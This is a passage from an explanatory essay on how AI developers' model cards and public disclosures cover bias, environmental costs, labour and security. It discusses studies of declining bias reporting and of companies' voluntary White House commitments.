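- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
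- unequal performance across groups;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously. Anyone with access to a chatbot can compare its answers about men and women, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data.

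Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped customers adopt a product or met a compliance requirement. This comes close to directly describing how the compliance and brand-risk framings work.

The study cannot show that testing for catastrophic risks replaced testing for bias. Reuel and colleagues surveyed joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and Apollo Research but excluded them from the data because the evaluations concerned subjects such as biosecurity. The data therefore cover only one side of the supposed shift. The study also measures only what companies report, and a company that stops publishing a bias score may still calculate it.

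Even a real decline in the average can occur without any developer changing what it does. Suppose ten developers all report bias tests one year, and ten new developers that report none join them the next. The share reporting bias tests falls from 100% to 50%, although the original ten all still report them. Following the same developers over time would avoid this problem.

Competition for staff also probably does not explain most of the missing disclosures. A company can run an existing bias benchmark automatically, and a biologist who works on weapons tests would not otherwise be measuring electricity use. Managers' attention is scarcer, and if they spend a two-hour launch meeting on cyberattacks and deception, nobody may ask why the bias results are missing. Developers also have other motives for silence. Electricity figures could help rivals estimate how much computing power went into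 a model, and details of pay could embarrass the company.

The newer cards suggest the pattern differs between companies. Anthropic still tested Opus 5.5 for bias and political even-handedness, alongside its work on weapons and misalignment. In the GPT-6 Astra card, no heading in the chapters on content, security and misalignment mentions bias, privacy, labour or the environment. Prandi and colleagues had found BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, in OpenAI's earlier documents. OpenAI may have moved bias into a broader test, and it still covers sensitive content at length, including hate in its image tests. If it dropped a separate bias test, it did so while expanding its alignment tests, but Anthropic's example shows that a developer can do similar work on catastrophic risks and still test for bias.

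### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to conduct internal and external red-teaming for societal risks as well as for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to publish reports on their models, including a discussion of the models' effects on fairness and bias.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average company got about half the available points. Scores were lowest on the promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A low score could mean that a company had broken its promise or that it had kept the promise without publishing evidence, and the public could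 not tell which. Companies do have good reason to keep some details of their security secret.

Since then, the largest developers have published more on some of these subjects. OpenAI now describes encryption and access controls for saved copies of Astra, and lets outside organisations such as SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute test its models and report on them. Laws in California and the EU now require the largest developers to publish some information about catastrophic risks. Those laws do not require reporting on fairness and bias, so a developer can comply with them without keeping the promise to report on those subjects.
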